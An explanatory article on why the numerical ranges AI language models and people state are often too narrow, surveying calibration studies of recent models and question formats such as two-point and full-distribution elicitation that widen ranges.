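# Eliciting honest interval estimates from AI systems when stated ranges are too narrow

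## What is a range estimate, and when is it too narrow?

A range estimate answers a numerical question with a lower value, an upper value, and a probability that the true number lies between them. For example, someone might be 90% sure that the Nile is between 5,000 and 8,000 kilometres long. The two values form the *stated range*, and the 90% is its *confidence level*. Researchers have many names for range estimates, including "credible intervals", "uncertainty intervals" and "fractile assessments" (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008, *Overconfidence in interval estimates*).

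Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce ranges too. A language model is a large mathematical function that developers have fitted to an enormous body of text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) that could come next. Software then picks one token, usually at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions. Many current models write out long working or run a calculation before they answer, but they still produce the final number token by token. This procedure doesn't ensure that a model is right nine times in ten when it says it is "90% sure".

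Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, used a very simple prompt to ask for ranges. It requested a lower and an upper bound and told the model how sure it should be, from 60% to 95%, that the answer fell between them. They asked each question five times because models choose tokens partly at random. In their example, the correct answer is three, the number of doses of an oral typhoid vaccine. One run gives a range of 1 to 2, and another gives 3 to 6.

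People who rely on an AI system need ranges because they can't judge from a single number how much to hold in reserve. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes an American manufacturer whose marketing staff projected sales of 23 to 35 units a day. The company built a highly automated factory to fit that range. A recession then pushed sales well below 23, and the plant ran up enormous losses. Someone who delegates planning, budgeting or risk assessment to an AI model must likewise set aside time, money or a safety margin based on an estimate they can't easily check. The danger grows when one estimate feeds into another. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, pointed to a study of nuclear reactor safety that assumed 5% and 95% limits for failure rates at each level of the analysis. They warned that if those limits are too close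 together at several levels, the errors compound instead of cancelling.

### The two ends are quantiles

A *quantile* is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. If a person's 5% quantile for the length of the Nile is 5,000 kilometres, they think there is a one in twenty chance that the river is shorter than that. A 90% range leaves out 10% of the probability, which is usually split evenly below and above the range, so the range runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. In general, for a confidence level of 1 − α, the ends are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) call this the central range in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*. They ask that it contain the truth often enough and that the truth fall below it as often as above it.

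Without such a convention, "a 90% range" is ambiguous, because the span from the 2% quantile to the 92% quantile also holds 90% of the probability. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019) makes a case for the shortest range that holds the required probability. For a symmetrical, single-peaked belief, the shortest range is the same as the central range. It sits lower than the central range when the belief is skewed towards high values, as with the cost of a building project that could run far over budget but is very unlikely to cost half the budget. The central range is more practical for questioning a model, because each end is defined separately and the questioner can ask for them one at a time.

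The right 90% range for a question depends on what the person or AI answering it knows. A hydrologist's range for the length of the Nile should be much narrower than a schoolchild's, and both can be right. A range is too narrow when it is narrower than the estimator's knowledge justifies, so you can detect this only by checking many of the estimator's answers.

### Coverage, and how many questions it takes

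*Coverage* is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value; psychologists call it the hit rate. A judge is *calibrated* if, over the long run, its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true, so its 90% ranges have 90% coverage. When coverage is below the stated confidence level, the judge shows *overprecision*, or too much certainty about an estimate.

Most later work builds on the experiments in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as a draft from 1969 and was published in 1982. Alpert and Raiffa asked students, most of them at Harvard Business School, for several quantiles of unknown quantities such as American egg production in 1965. The true value should have fallen outside the range between a student's 1% and 99% quantiles 2% of the time. In the first experiment, it fell outside 46% of the time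 for the group that gave those two quantiles, according to the table in Lichtenstein and colleagues. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) gives 42% for the study.

Misses on that scale leave no room for doubt, but an overseer will often have only a handful of answers to go on. Suppose a model gives ten 90% ranges and six of them contain the truth. Each range from a calibrated judge has a 0.9 chance of containing the truth, so if the questions are unrelated, the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly six is 210 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about 1.1%, and the chance of six or fewer is about 1.3%. That is decent evidence of overprecision, though among eighty calibrated models tested this way, about one should do as badly by luck. Eight out of ten would be very weak evidence, since a calibrated judge gets eight or fewer about 26% of the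 time.

Asking more questions reduces the chance variation in coverage. With 100 questions, the standard error (the typical size of that variation) is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. A calibrated judge will usually land between 84% and 96%, and a coverage of 60% would be ten standard errors below the 90% target. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. A hundred sales forecasts upset by the same recession are closer to one question than to a hundred. Lichtenstein and colleagues also warn that a small set of questions may by chance include too many that mislead nearly everyone.

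A calibrated judge's 90% ranges miss one time in ten, so a hit or miss on one question can never show whether that range was wide enough. Anyone who has to act on a single estimate can know only how often the same model's past ranges on similar questions contained the true answer.

### Why coverage is not enough

Coverage is easy to raise by widening ranges. A range from zero to a trillion contains nearly every quantity anyone is likely to ask about, but it is useless. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $500,000. Estimates of $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000 both contain the price, but only the first would help a buyer decide what to bid. People can prefer a more informative range even when it is wrong. Yaniv and Foster report that respondents compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300".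 Although they knew the true number was 159, 90% of them preferred the narrower range, which did not contain it.

Statisticians put calibration first, then prefer the narrowest ranges that achieve it. The *interval score*, where lower is better, combines both criteria by adding a range's width to a penalty for missing the true value.

A model's ranges can have perfect coverage and a sensible average width and still be unreliable, because ranges that are too wide offset ranges that are too narrow. If a model gave far too wide a range for nine questions in ten and far too narrow a range for the tenth, its coverage would be 90%, but none of its ranges would be trustworthy. Allen and colleagues call the usual check on average coverage "relatively weak" for this reason. The standard remedy is to group the ranges, for instance by subject or width, and check the coverage of each group.

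Coverage can be low because ranges are too narrow or because they are off-centre, and *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) separates the two. A model that habitually underestimates how long jobs take could have low coverage even with ranges of a reasonable width, and moving them upward would help more than widening them. It is therefore useful to record both the width of each range and the distance from its midpoint to the truth. McKenzie and colleagues did so when they asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% ranges about both the industry and the university. On their own subject, each group gave narrower ranges with midpoints closer to the truth than the other group did. The two effects offset each other, so coverage was about the same and would not on its own have shown the experts' advantage.

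Coverage also doesn't measure how far off a judge's widths are. For each of 43 people who had given 95% ranges, Yaniv and Foster calculated the factor by which those ranges would have to be widened to contain the truth 95% of the time. The median factor was 17, and the lowest was 5. These factors depend heavily on the worst few misses, so they overstate how narrow a typical range was. But they show that a modest widening, such as doubling every range, would not have made any of these people calibrated.

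### Overprecision and other kinds of overconfidence

People use "overconfidence" to mean several different faults. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate them with the example of a ten-question quiz. A student who believes she got five answers right when she got three has *overestimated* her performance. If she thinks her score was the best in the class when half the class did better, she has *overplaced* herself. She is *overprecise* if the range of scores she considers likely is too narrow. Suppose 100 students are each at least 90% sure they scored below five, but 20 of them scored above five. As a group, the students were too certain that they had done badly. Overprecision can therefore accompany a low opinion of oneself, and a model that constantly apologises for its limitations may still give ranges that are far too narrow.

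Many studies, of both people and models, ask for an answer and then for the probability that it is correct. Moore and Healy point out that this kind of test can't distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overrating one's performance on that question. Giving a range for something like a river's length doesn't involve judging one's own performance, so it measures overprecision more cleanly.

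### Two meanings of "honest"

After their first results, Alpert and Raiffa showed new groups of students how badly they had done and pleaded with them: "Be honest with yourselves! Admit what you don't know!" *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) reports that the coverage of the students' 50% ranges rose from 33% to 43%. The students may have had doubts that they were leaving out of their answers, as the plea implies, or they may have accurately reported beliefs that were too certain.

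Weather forecasters have long distinguished these possibilities. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, uses "consistency" for the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment, and "quality" for the match between forecasts and what then happens. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, defining *faithful* uncertainty as agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its internal state, regardless of the facts. But according to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), existing studies mainly examine whether a model's confidence tracks how often it is correct.

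Faithfulness is hard to check in people. Brooks and Doswell (1996) declined to assess it for weather forecasts because they had no access to what the forecasters privately thought. With a language model, a researcher can at least ask the same question a hundred times and measure how much the answers vary. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) defines a model's confidence in a statement as the rate at which its sampled responses do not contradict that statement. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the same idea to score a response. It rates each sentence from 0 to 1 on how decisive it sounds and on how confident the model is by its samples, then subtracts the average gap between the two ratings from 1. This working definition of belief is imperfect because the spread of the samples also depends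 on how much randomness the software allows.

Under this definition, a model's ranges can be faithful but badly calibrated, or well calibrated but unfaithful. Suppose a model's sampled estimates of the hours a job will take form a bell curve around 40, with a standard deviation of 10. The central 90% of that curve runs from about 24 to 56. If the model states a 90% range of 30 to 50, it is unfaithful, because only about 68% of its own estimates fall in that range. If it states 24 to 56, it is faithful, but it is still badly calibrated if about half of such jobs take 70 hours. Conversely, a model that has learned to double the width of every range before stating it might reach 90% coverage with ranges that don't match its own estimates.

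A person deciding how many hours to set aside needs a calibrated range, but not necessarily a faithful one. Faithfulness matters for choosing a remedy. If a model's own answers vary more widely than its stated range, they already show the uncertainty, and a better question might get the model to state it. If the answers cluster tightly around a wrong value, rewording the request will help only if it leads the model to reconsider its estimate. Otherwise, widening the range requires further training or a correction based on the model's past errors.

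## How often do the ranges AI models state contain the true value?

In most tests, the ranges that AI models state contain the true value much less often than they should, but the shortfall varies widely. In one study, 95% ranges from the worst model contained the true value about 9% of the time. In another, 80% ranges from five recent models contained it so close to 80% of the time that chance could explain the difference. Much of this variation comes from the questions, because the same model can be nearly calibrated on one set and give ranges that are far too narrow on another.

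### Puzzles, forecasts and statistics

Fermi questions ask for a rough estimate of something nobody would normally look up, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a test called FermiEval from Fermi questions written for the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Each answer is a power of ten, such as 10¹³ for the pennies. The researchers gave 500 test questions to three small, cheap models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model from xAI. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the right power of ten about 65% of the time.

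Bahaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on almost 7,000 questions about finance, medicine and general knowledge. The models' 95% confidence ranges contained the true value least often for GPT-3.5-turbo on finance questions (6%) and most often for GPT-4o-mini on general knowledge (67%).

All of these models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven stronger ones on forecasts, using 1,000 questions generated from news articles about outcomes that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. One question was about the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% range. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage,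 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 (76.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.3%). DeepSeek v3.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), had the lowest, 61.5%. With 1,000 questions the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so all eleven models missed the 90% target by too much for luck to explain, though GPT-5.4's small lead over GPT-5.1 (74.6%) could easily be luck.

Coverage was far lower when Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for population statistics. They drew 100 questions from each of four sources: a personality survey, the American health survey NHANES, an international collection of health statistics, and job data from the website Glassdoor. They calculated the answers from the raw data, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in print. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and most were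 tested at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Across all combinations of model and effort level, 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time.

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) used two of the same sources and got a more mixed result. Its 178 questions were about averages and proportions for randomly chosen groups in NHANES, Glassdoor and PitchBook, a database of company finances. Six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, gave a probability distribution for each answer by choosing a standard shape, such as a bell curve, and setting its centre and spread. When bell curves are calibrated, 80% of true values lie within about 1.3 standard deviations of the centre. On the PitchBook questions, even the best models' ranges had to extend 2.5 to 3 standard deviations from the centre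 to contain 80% of true values. The models were overprecise on NHANES too, but on Glassdoor their distributions were wider than their errors justified.

### Models released since mid-2026

Two studies include models from mid-2026 or later, and their results point in opposite directions.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked what effects the studies would find. The results first appeared in 2026, after each model's training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers. Vivalt asked for the 10% and 90% quantiles, which together make an 80% range. The ranges from GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the effects the studies found, depending on the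 model, and none of the five rates differed from 80% by more than chance would allow. Ranges from the older GPT-5.1 contained only 65.3%.

This is the best result for any group of models so far, but the test could have missed a moderate shortfall. Effects from the same paper are not independent, so the effective sample size is much smaller than 1,459. GPT-6 Astra, which has the most recent training data, could be tested on only 21 papers.

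In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) also asked models for the size of effects, but gave them data to analyse. Each task describes an invented situation, such as a subsidy that leads farmers to irrigate and so affects soil erosion. The model receives a table of artificial data and can write and run code. The researchers know the true effect because they generated the data. In many tasks, they replaced an important variable with several noisy measurements of it.

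The 95% ranges stated by twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, contained the true effect 39% of the time. Coverage was 56% on an exam modelled on real datasets and 37% on a harder one. GPT-6 Astra's coverage was 46%. Three quarters of the misses were ranges centred near the true effect but too narrow, so the models had usually estimated the effect well but overstated their precision. The quality of a range also depended on chance. When Leban and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a smaller set of tasks ten times, its yes-or-no answers barely changed between attempts, but its ranges varied a great deal.

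### How much too narrow are the ranges?

Coverage of 65% is a much worse result for 99% ranges than for 80% ranges, so comparing these figures requires a common scale. One rough measure is the factor by which the ranges would have to widen to reach their confidence level. If the errors follow a bell curve and each range is centred on the model's estimate, this factor is z(confidence level) / z(coverage), where z(p) is the number of standard deviations on either side of the centre that contains a share p of the curve. For FermiEval's 99% ranges, the factor is 2.58 / 0.93, or about 2.8.

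| Study | Questions | Models | Confidence level | Coverage | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahaj and colleagues | Finance, medicine, general knowledge | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 6–67% | 2.0–25 |
| Epstein and colleagues | Fermi questions | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a Grok model | 99% | 65% on average | 2.8 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | Eleven, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 9–44% | 3.4–17 |
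| Qin and Andriushchenko | News forecasts | Eleven, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 | 90% | 61.5–79.1% | 1.3–1.9 |
| Vivalt | Results of economics studies | GPT-5.1 | 80% | 65.3% | 1.4 |
| Vivalt | Results of economics studies | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, Claude Fable 5 | 80% | 74.7–82.9% | 0.9–1.1 |
| Leban and colleagues | Effects estimated from data | Twelve, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 95% | 39% on average | 3.8 |

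The 98% ranges given by Alpert and Raiffa's students contained the truth about 54% of the time, which gives a factor of 3.1, so people fall within the same span. All these factors are probably too low, because real errors include more extreme misses than a bell curve would predict. Yaniv and Foster's much larger factors for people reflect such misses.

### Why coverage varies so much

Both recent studies included GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Their ranges were about the right width on Vivalt's questions, but the twelve models' ranges on the data-analysis tasks needed to be almost four times as wide. Older models' results also depend on the question. GPT-4o-mini's 95% ranges contained the correct answer to 67% of Bahaj and colleagues' general-knowledge questions and 21% of their finance questions.

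Several features of Vivalt's task may have helped. The models had a detailed plan of each study, and most of the effects were small, so a modest range around a small number would contain many of them. Vivalt also told the models to allow for both uncertainty about the effect itself and the chance variation that comes from studying a limited number of people. In the data-analysis tasks, the models had to work out the sources of error for themselves. Standard statistical software reports a range that reflects chance variation in the sample, and a model that copied this range into its answer would leave out the error from noisy measurements. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the ranges were well centred but too narrow, and why coverage was lower on the harder exam, where the measurements were noisiest.

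Ambiguous wording may explain part of the very low coverage that Hobor and colleagues found. One of their sample questions asks what percentage of Germans are "extremely high" in conscientiousness, without saying what score counts as extremely high. It also asks for a "95% confidence interval", which for a survey percentage normally refers to sampling error alone, and that is tiny in a large survey. Some models may therefore have given a range for the survey's precision instead of the intended range for their own uncertainty. Renda and colleagues explicitly told their models to express uncertainty about the population figure, and they found milder overprecision on NHANES and none on Glassdoor. But they also used different models and questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

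Many ranges also missed because they were in the wrong place. On the NHANES questions that asked for a percentage, the median estimate in Hobor and colleagues' study was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. A range around 18% has to be very wide to reach 40%. In Renda and colleagues' study, models tended to guess too high, and true values fell in the lowest quarter of the models' distributions more often than they should. An overseer therefore can't correct the ranges by shifting them all in the same direction.

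#### Larger and newer models

Larger models' ranges usually contain the true value more often. In Hobor and colleagues' study, 42.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained it, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But Opus was also much more accurate, with a median error of about 23% of the true value, against about 90% for Haiku. More accurate estimates make ranges of the same width more likely to contain the true value, so the larger models' higher rate is weak evidence that they judge their own uncertainty better.

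Newer models also tend to have higher coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models improved from one generation to the next, and Vivalt found a clear gap between GPT-5.1 and its successors. But GPT-5.5, though recent, came eleventh of twelve in overall score on both of Leban and colleagues' exams, largely because some of its estimates and ranges were wildly wrong when the measurements were noisy.

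#### Large quantities

Models' ranges contain the true value less often when that value is large. In QuantSightBench, most models' ranges covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10. For values above 100,000, most models covered less than 65%, and several covered less than half. This may be partly because there are few plausible values when the answer is a small whole number, and a range from 2 to 6 covers most of them, while a company's revenue or a country's exports could plausibly be any of a huge number of values.

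Some ranges for large quantities missed by a wide margin. Qin and Andriushchenko calculated the interval score on logarithms, so it reflects the factor by which a range misses. For 90% ranges, the penalty is 20 times the logarithm of that factor. Gemini 3 Pro's average score on quantities above 100,000 was 23.7. If half of its ranges missed, a typical miss would have been off by a factor of about ten. Confusion over units could produce errors like this. Renda and colleagues left the small model Llama 3.1 8B out of most of their analysis because it misread units and its errors were orders of magnitude larger than the other models'. If a range is in thousands and the answer is in millions, no sensible amount of widening will make the range contain the answer, so an overseer should check the units before judging the width.

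#### Searching and unanswered questions

Access to news articles raised coverage in QuantSightBench, mostly for the open-weight models. But coverage was about 86% when a model stopped after one round of searching and about 65% when it used five. Qin and Andriushchenko think models search longer on harder questions and that the extra searching did no harm. If they are right, a long search is a useful warning that the resulting range is less likely to contain the true value.

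A study that calculates coverage only from the answers it receives will favour models that leave hard questions unanswered. At low reasoning effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 88.8% of Hobor and colleagues' questions, mostly because it used up its token allowance on reasoning. Its median error on the few it did answer was 5.9%. At high effort it answered every question, and its median error rose to 24.2%. Gemini 3 Pro showed the same pattern more mildly. Most of the other missing answers were refusals or requests for clarification, which are often the right response to a vague question.

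### Do ranges widen when the request is for more confidence?

A model with a bell-shaped belief about a quantity should give a 95% range 2.3 times as wide as its 60% range, and a 99% range about 1.6 times as wide as its 90% range. The width of older models' ranges barely changed with the requested confidence level.

On Bahaj and colleagues' general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the true value 69% of the time when the researchers asked for 60% confidence and 67% of the time when they asked for 95%. The ranges were therefore too wide at the 60% level and far too narrow at the 95% level. On medical questions, the ranges contained the true value 60% of the time at both levels, so a test at the 60% level alone would have made the model look perfectly calibrated.

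They also report that the width of a range had almost no correlation with the requested confidence. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage, because they pooled questions whose answers ran from single digits to nearly ten trillion. A few very wide ranges could hide a consistent change in all the others.

FermiEval shows the same thing at higher confidence levels. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges, and differences this small could be chance. Asking this model for 99% ranges would therefore not have achieved even 90% coverage. Epstein and colleagues required both ends of each range to be whole powers of ten, which could hide some widening. If a 90% range spans two powers of ten, the matching 95% range should span 2.4, which rounds back to two. But the 99% range should span 3.1, so rounding can't explain why coverage stayed flat up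 to the 99% level.

Qin and Andriushchenko asked three later models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. All three gave wider ranges at higher confidence levels, but the ranges contained the true value too rarely at every level, and the shortfall grew as the level rose. Vivalt's good result is for 80% ranges only, so it doesn't show that the same models could give reliable 95% or 99% ranges, which depend on judging rarer outcomes.

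### Are ranges wider where errors are larger?

An overseer can still use ranges that are too narrow overall to see which estimates to trust least, provided that the model gives wider ranges when its estimates are worse. Vivalt sorted each model's forecasts into five groups by width and found that groups with wider ranges generally had larger errors. Some of this pattern may arise because smaller experiments produce noisier results and a model can often see from the plan how many people will take part.

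In QuantSightBench, all eleven models had larger errors where their ranges were wider, though the strength of this relationship varied considerably. The method exaggerates the relationship because Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width and the error by the true value. When the true value is much smaller than a model's estimate, both quotients are large, even if the model did not widen its range to reflect the question's difficulty.

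Renda and colleagues ranked each model's answers by stated uncertainty and by error, then compared the two rankings. Answers with wider stated uncertainty tended to have larger errors on NHANES, but not reliably on Glassdoor or PitchBook. The strength of this relationship depended more on the subject than on the model, so an overseer would need to check it separately for each kind of question.

Ranges that are too narrow are easier to repair if their widths rise and fall with the model's errors, because multiplying them all by the same factor could make them reliable. Otherwise, using a single factor will leave the ranges for hard questions too narrow and make those for easy questions needlessly wide.

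## How much do people's ranges change with the way the question is asked?

People's ranges change a great deal with the way the question is asked, although someone with a definite belief about a quantity should give the same 90% range however they are asked. When researchers have changed only the format, the share of ranges containing the true value has risen by between 0 and 45 percentage points. The formats that raise this share do so by getting people to give wider ranges or attach a lower probability to them, and they do little to bring the estimates themselves closer to the truth.

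### Asking for each end separately

The usual range format asks for both ends in one question, such as "Give two numbers so that you are 80% sure the answer lies between them." In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) compared this with a two-point format. One question asked for a low value that the truth had a 90% chance of exceeding, and a separate question asked for a high value that the truth had a 90% chance of staying below. The two answers form an 80% range, and a consistent judge would give the same two numbers in both formats.

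People's ranges contained the truth about 39% of the time in the range format and about 57% in the two-point format. The ranges needed to be 2.5 times as wide in the range format and 1.6 times as wide in the two-point format, according to the bell-curve calculation used for the models. Splitting the question closed a little under half of the gap to 80%, a good improvement for one extra question, but the ranges were still much too narrow.

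Soll and Klayman also tried a three-point format, which adds a question about the median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Coverage did not depend on whether people gave the median before, between or after the two ends, so giving the median first did not seem to make people set the ends too close to it.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, examined the same worry with questions whose answers are percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. People gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Half gave a best estimate before these answers and half afterwards, and the order made no difference to calibration. Block and Harper found that writing down a best estimate first even reduced overprecision.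 A questioner who needs both a best estimate and a range can therefore ask for the best estimate before or after the range.

Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, separated the two ends more completely by asking some participants for only a lower end and others for only an upper end. A range assembled from these single ends was wider than the ranges of participants who gave both. The extra effort of answering twice therefore can't be the only reason separate questions help, because the people who gave single ends answered once.

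### Judging a range instead of producing one

People often doubt their own ranges. As the title of Teigen and Jørgensen's paper states, a range that someone produced as 90% certain may seem only 50% certain when they are asked how likely it is to contain the true value. Interval evaluation makes use of this by having the questioner supply the range and ask for that probability.

Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, had one group of students produce ranges and another group evaluate the same ranges. Twenty students each produced 120 ranges for the populations of countries that a computer drew from a United Nations list of 188. Each request set a confidence level of 50%, 75% or 100%, for example by asking for the smallest range within which the student was 75% certain that the population of Burma fell. Twenty more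 students each saw one producer's ranges as statements, such as "The population of Burma lies between X and Y millions", and chose the probability that each statement was true, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

Because the ranges were the same, so was their coverage, and any difference in overprecision had to come from the probability. The producers were extremely overprecise. The evaluators' average probability was only about 10 percentage points higher than the coverage. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, reached the same conclusion from two experiments, in which evaluation "almost abolished" the bias. The same three researchers wrote both papers, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

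Evaluation doesn't widen any range; it gives an existing range a more realistic probability. That is no help to someone who needs a 90% range and learns that the one in hand is worth 60%. Winman and colleagues therefore devised an adaptive procedure, which Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) describe in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*. It works as follows:

1. The questioner chooses a confidence level, such as 90%.
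2. The questioner shows a range built around a starting value, which can be the judge's own guess, another person's guess or a random number.
3. The judge states the probability that this range contains the truth.
4. If the probability is above 90%, the next range is narrower. If it is below 90%, the next range is wider.
5. The questions stop when the judge's probability matches the chosen level.

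Ranges were less overprecise when people judged how likely a series of suggested ranges were to be right than when they produced a range themselves. For example, someone whose best guess for the length of the Nile is 6,500 kilometres might first see a range of 6,000 to 7,000 and call it 50% likely, then 5,000 to 8,000 (95%), then 5,300 to 7,700 (90%). The last becomes their 90% range.

The improvement lasted only as long as the format was used. After judging 120 ranges, Hansson and colleagues' evaluators produced their own, which were about as overprecise as those of students who had never evaluated any. Haran and colleagues report the same return to overprecision after the adaptive procedure. A questioner who wants the benefit of evaluation therefore has to use it every time.

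The benefit would probably also be smaller when people evaluate their own ranges. Hansson and colleagues' evaluators judged ranges that someone else had produced, and an evaluator who remembers different countries from the producer has additional evidence to use. The researchers say the difference between producing and evaluating would have vanished if both people had drawn on exactly the same memories.

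#### Letting people choose the confidence level

In a simpler variant, people give a range first and then their confidence in it. Teigen and Jørgensen found that people were less overprecise this way than when the question fixed the confidence level in advance. Some protocols for questioning experts follow this order. An ecologist estimating the number of native plant species in a region, for example, gives the lowest realistic number, the highest realistic number, a best estimate, and then the chance that the true number lies between the lowest and highest. In the doctoral dissertation *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran reviewed this protocol along with interval evaluation and two-point questions, judged the reductions in overprecision to be modest, and wrote that none of the methods had removed the bias. This assessment is less favorable than Winman and colleagues' "almost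 abolished", and the 10 points that remained in the population experiment fall between the two.

When the question does fix the confidence level, the choice of level affects calibration. Budescu and Du (2007), as summarised by Mandel and colleagues, found that people's 50% ranges were too wide, their 70% ranges about right and their 90% ranges too narrow. Sometimes people's ranges barely change with the level. A forum essay that Mandelkern co-wrote cites a study in which 99% ranges were not measurably wider than 75% ranges, although students in a study by Hansson and colleagues did give wider ranges at higher levels. When ranges barely change with the level, good calibration at one level may be a coincidence, as it was for GPT-4o-mini's medical ranges.

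### Spreading probability over every possible value

Haran and colleagues went further and replaced the range question with a full-distribution format called SPIES. The questioner divides all possible values into bins, and the respondent gives each bin a probability so that the total is 100%. Software then calculates a range at whatever confidence level the questioner wants.

The calculation starts from the most probable bin and adds neighbouring bins until one more would take the total past 90%. It then adds just enough of the most probable adjacent bin to reach 90%. Suppose someone forecasting a temperature in Fahrenheit gives 15% to the fifties, 40% to the sixties, 25% to the seventies and 20% to the eighties. The calculation starts with the sixties, then adds the seventies to reach 65% and the eighties to reach 85%. The remaining 5% is a third of the probability in the fifties, so it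 adds the top third of that bin. The range is about 57°F to 90°F.

The remaining 10% of the probability all lies below this range, so the method approximates the shortest 90% range rather than the central one. A questioner could use the same answers to calculate the central range, which would run from about 53°F to 88°F.

#### Temperatures in Pittsburgh and Washington

In their first experiment, Haran and colleagues asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead, using each of three formats. Haran's dissertation gives the wording. In the range format, the researchers asked for a low and a high number "so that you are 90% sure" that the temperature would lie between them. In the two-point format, they asked for "a number sufficiently high that you are 95% sure" that the temperature would be below it, and for a matching low number. The SPIES format had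 nine bins, from below 40°F to 110°F or above.

Coverage was 88% for SPIES and 74% for both the two-point and range formats. Two-point questions thus gave no gain over the range format, compared with a gain of 18 points in Soll and Klayman's study. This is odd, because the two-point ranges averaged 33 degrees, about as wide as the SPIES ranges (32 degrees) and much wider than the range-format ones (24 degrees). Haran and colleagues point out that eight of the two-point ranges extended below 30°F or above 119°F. A few very wide ranges can raise the average width a lot while adding little to coverage. The design may also have hidden differences between the formats. Each person used all three in a random order that the researchers did not record, and an answer in one format could have influenced the next.

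The 103 forecasts in this experiment were also far from independent, because the actual temperatures fell between 67°F and 73°F. The 88% is therefore poor evidence that SPIES makes people calibrated. The comparison between formats is more reliable, since people forecast temperatures for the same days in all three.

The gap between formats was larger in the second experiment, in which Haran and colleagues asked 116 Americans online to forecast the temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead. Each person used only one format, and coverage was 74% with SPIES and 29% with the range format. But only 24 people used the range format, and just seven of their ranges were successful. The actual temperatures were again similar for everyone, between 31°F and 40°F. In the first experiment, range-format coverage had been 74% on almost the same question, though the participants were local residents rather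 than people from across the country. Neither figure is strong evidence of how people's ranges perform in general.

#### Years of presidential elections

The third experiment is more convincing because it used sixteen different quantities. In a laboratory, 334 people estimated the year each of sixteen twentieth-century American presidents first won election. Each person gave 90% ranges for eight presidents and used SPIES for the other eight, with one bin for each decade. The stated ranges contained the correct year 54% of the time, compared with 77% for the SPIES ranges.

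The SPIES ranges had higher coverage but were also twice as wide, averaging 36 years against 18 for the stated ranges. If errors followed a bell curve around the middle of each range, doubling the width would have raised coverage from 54% to about 86%. The actual rise was smaller, so some of the extra width must have gone to presidents whose dates people already had roughly right, or to ranges so far off that they would still miss the date when doubled.

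### How much of the width comes from the bins?

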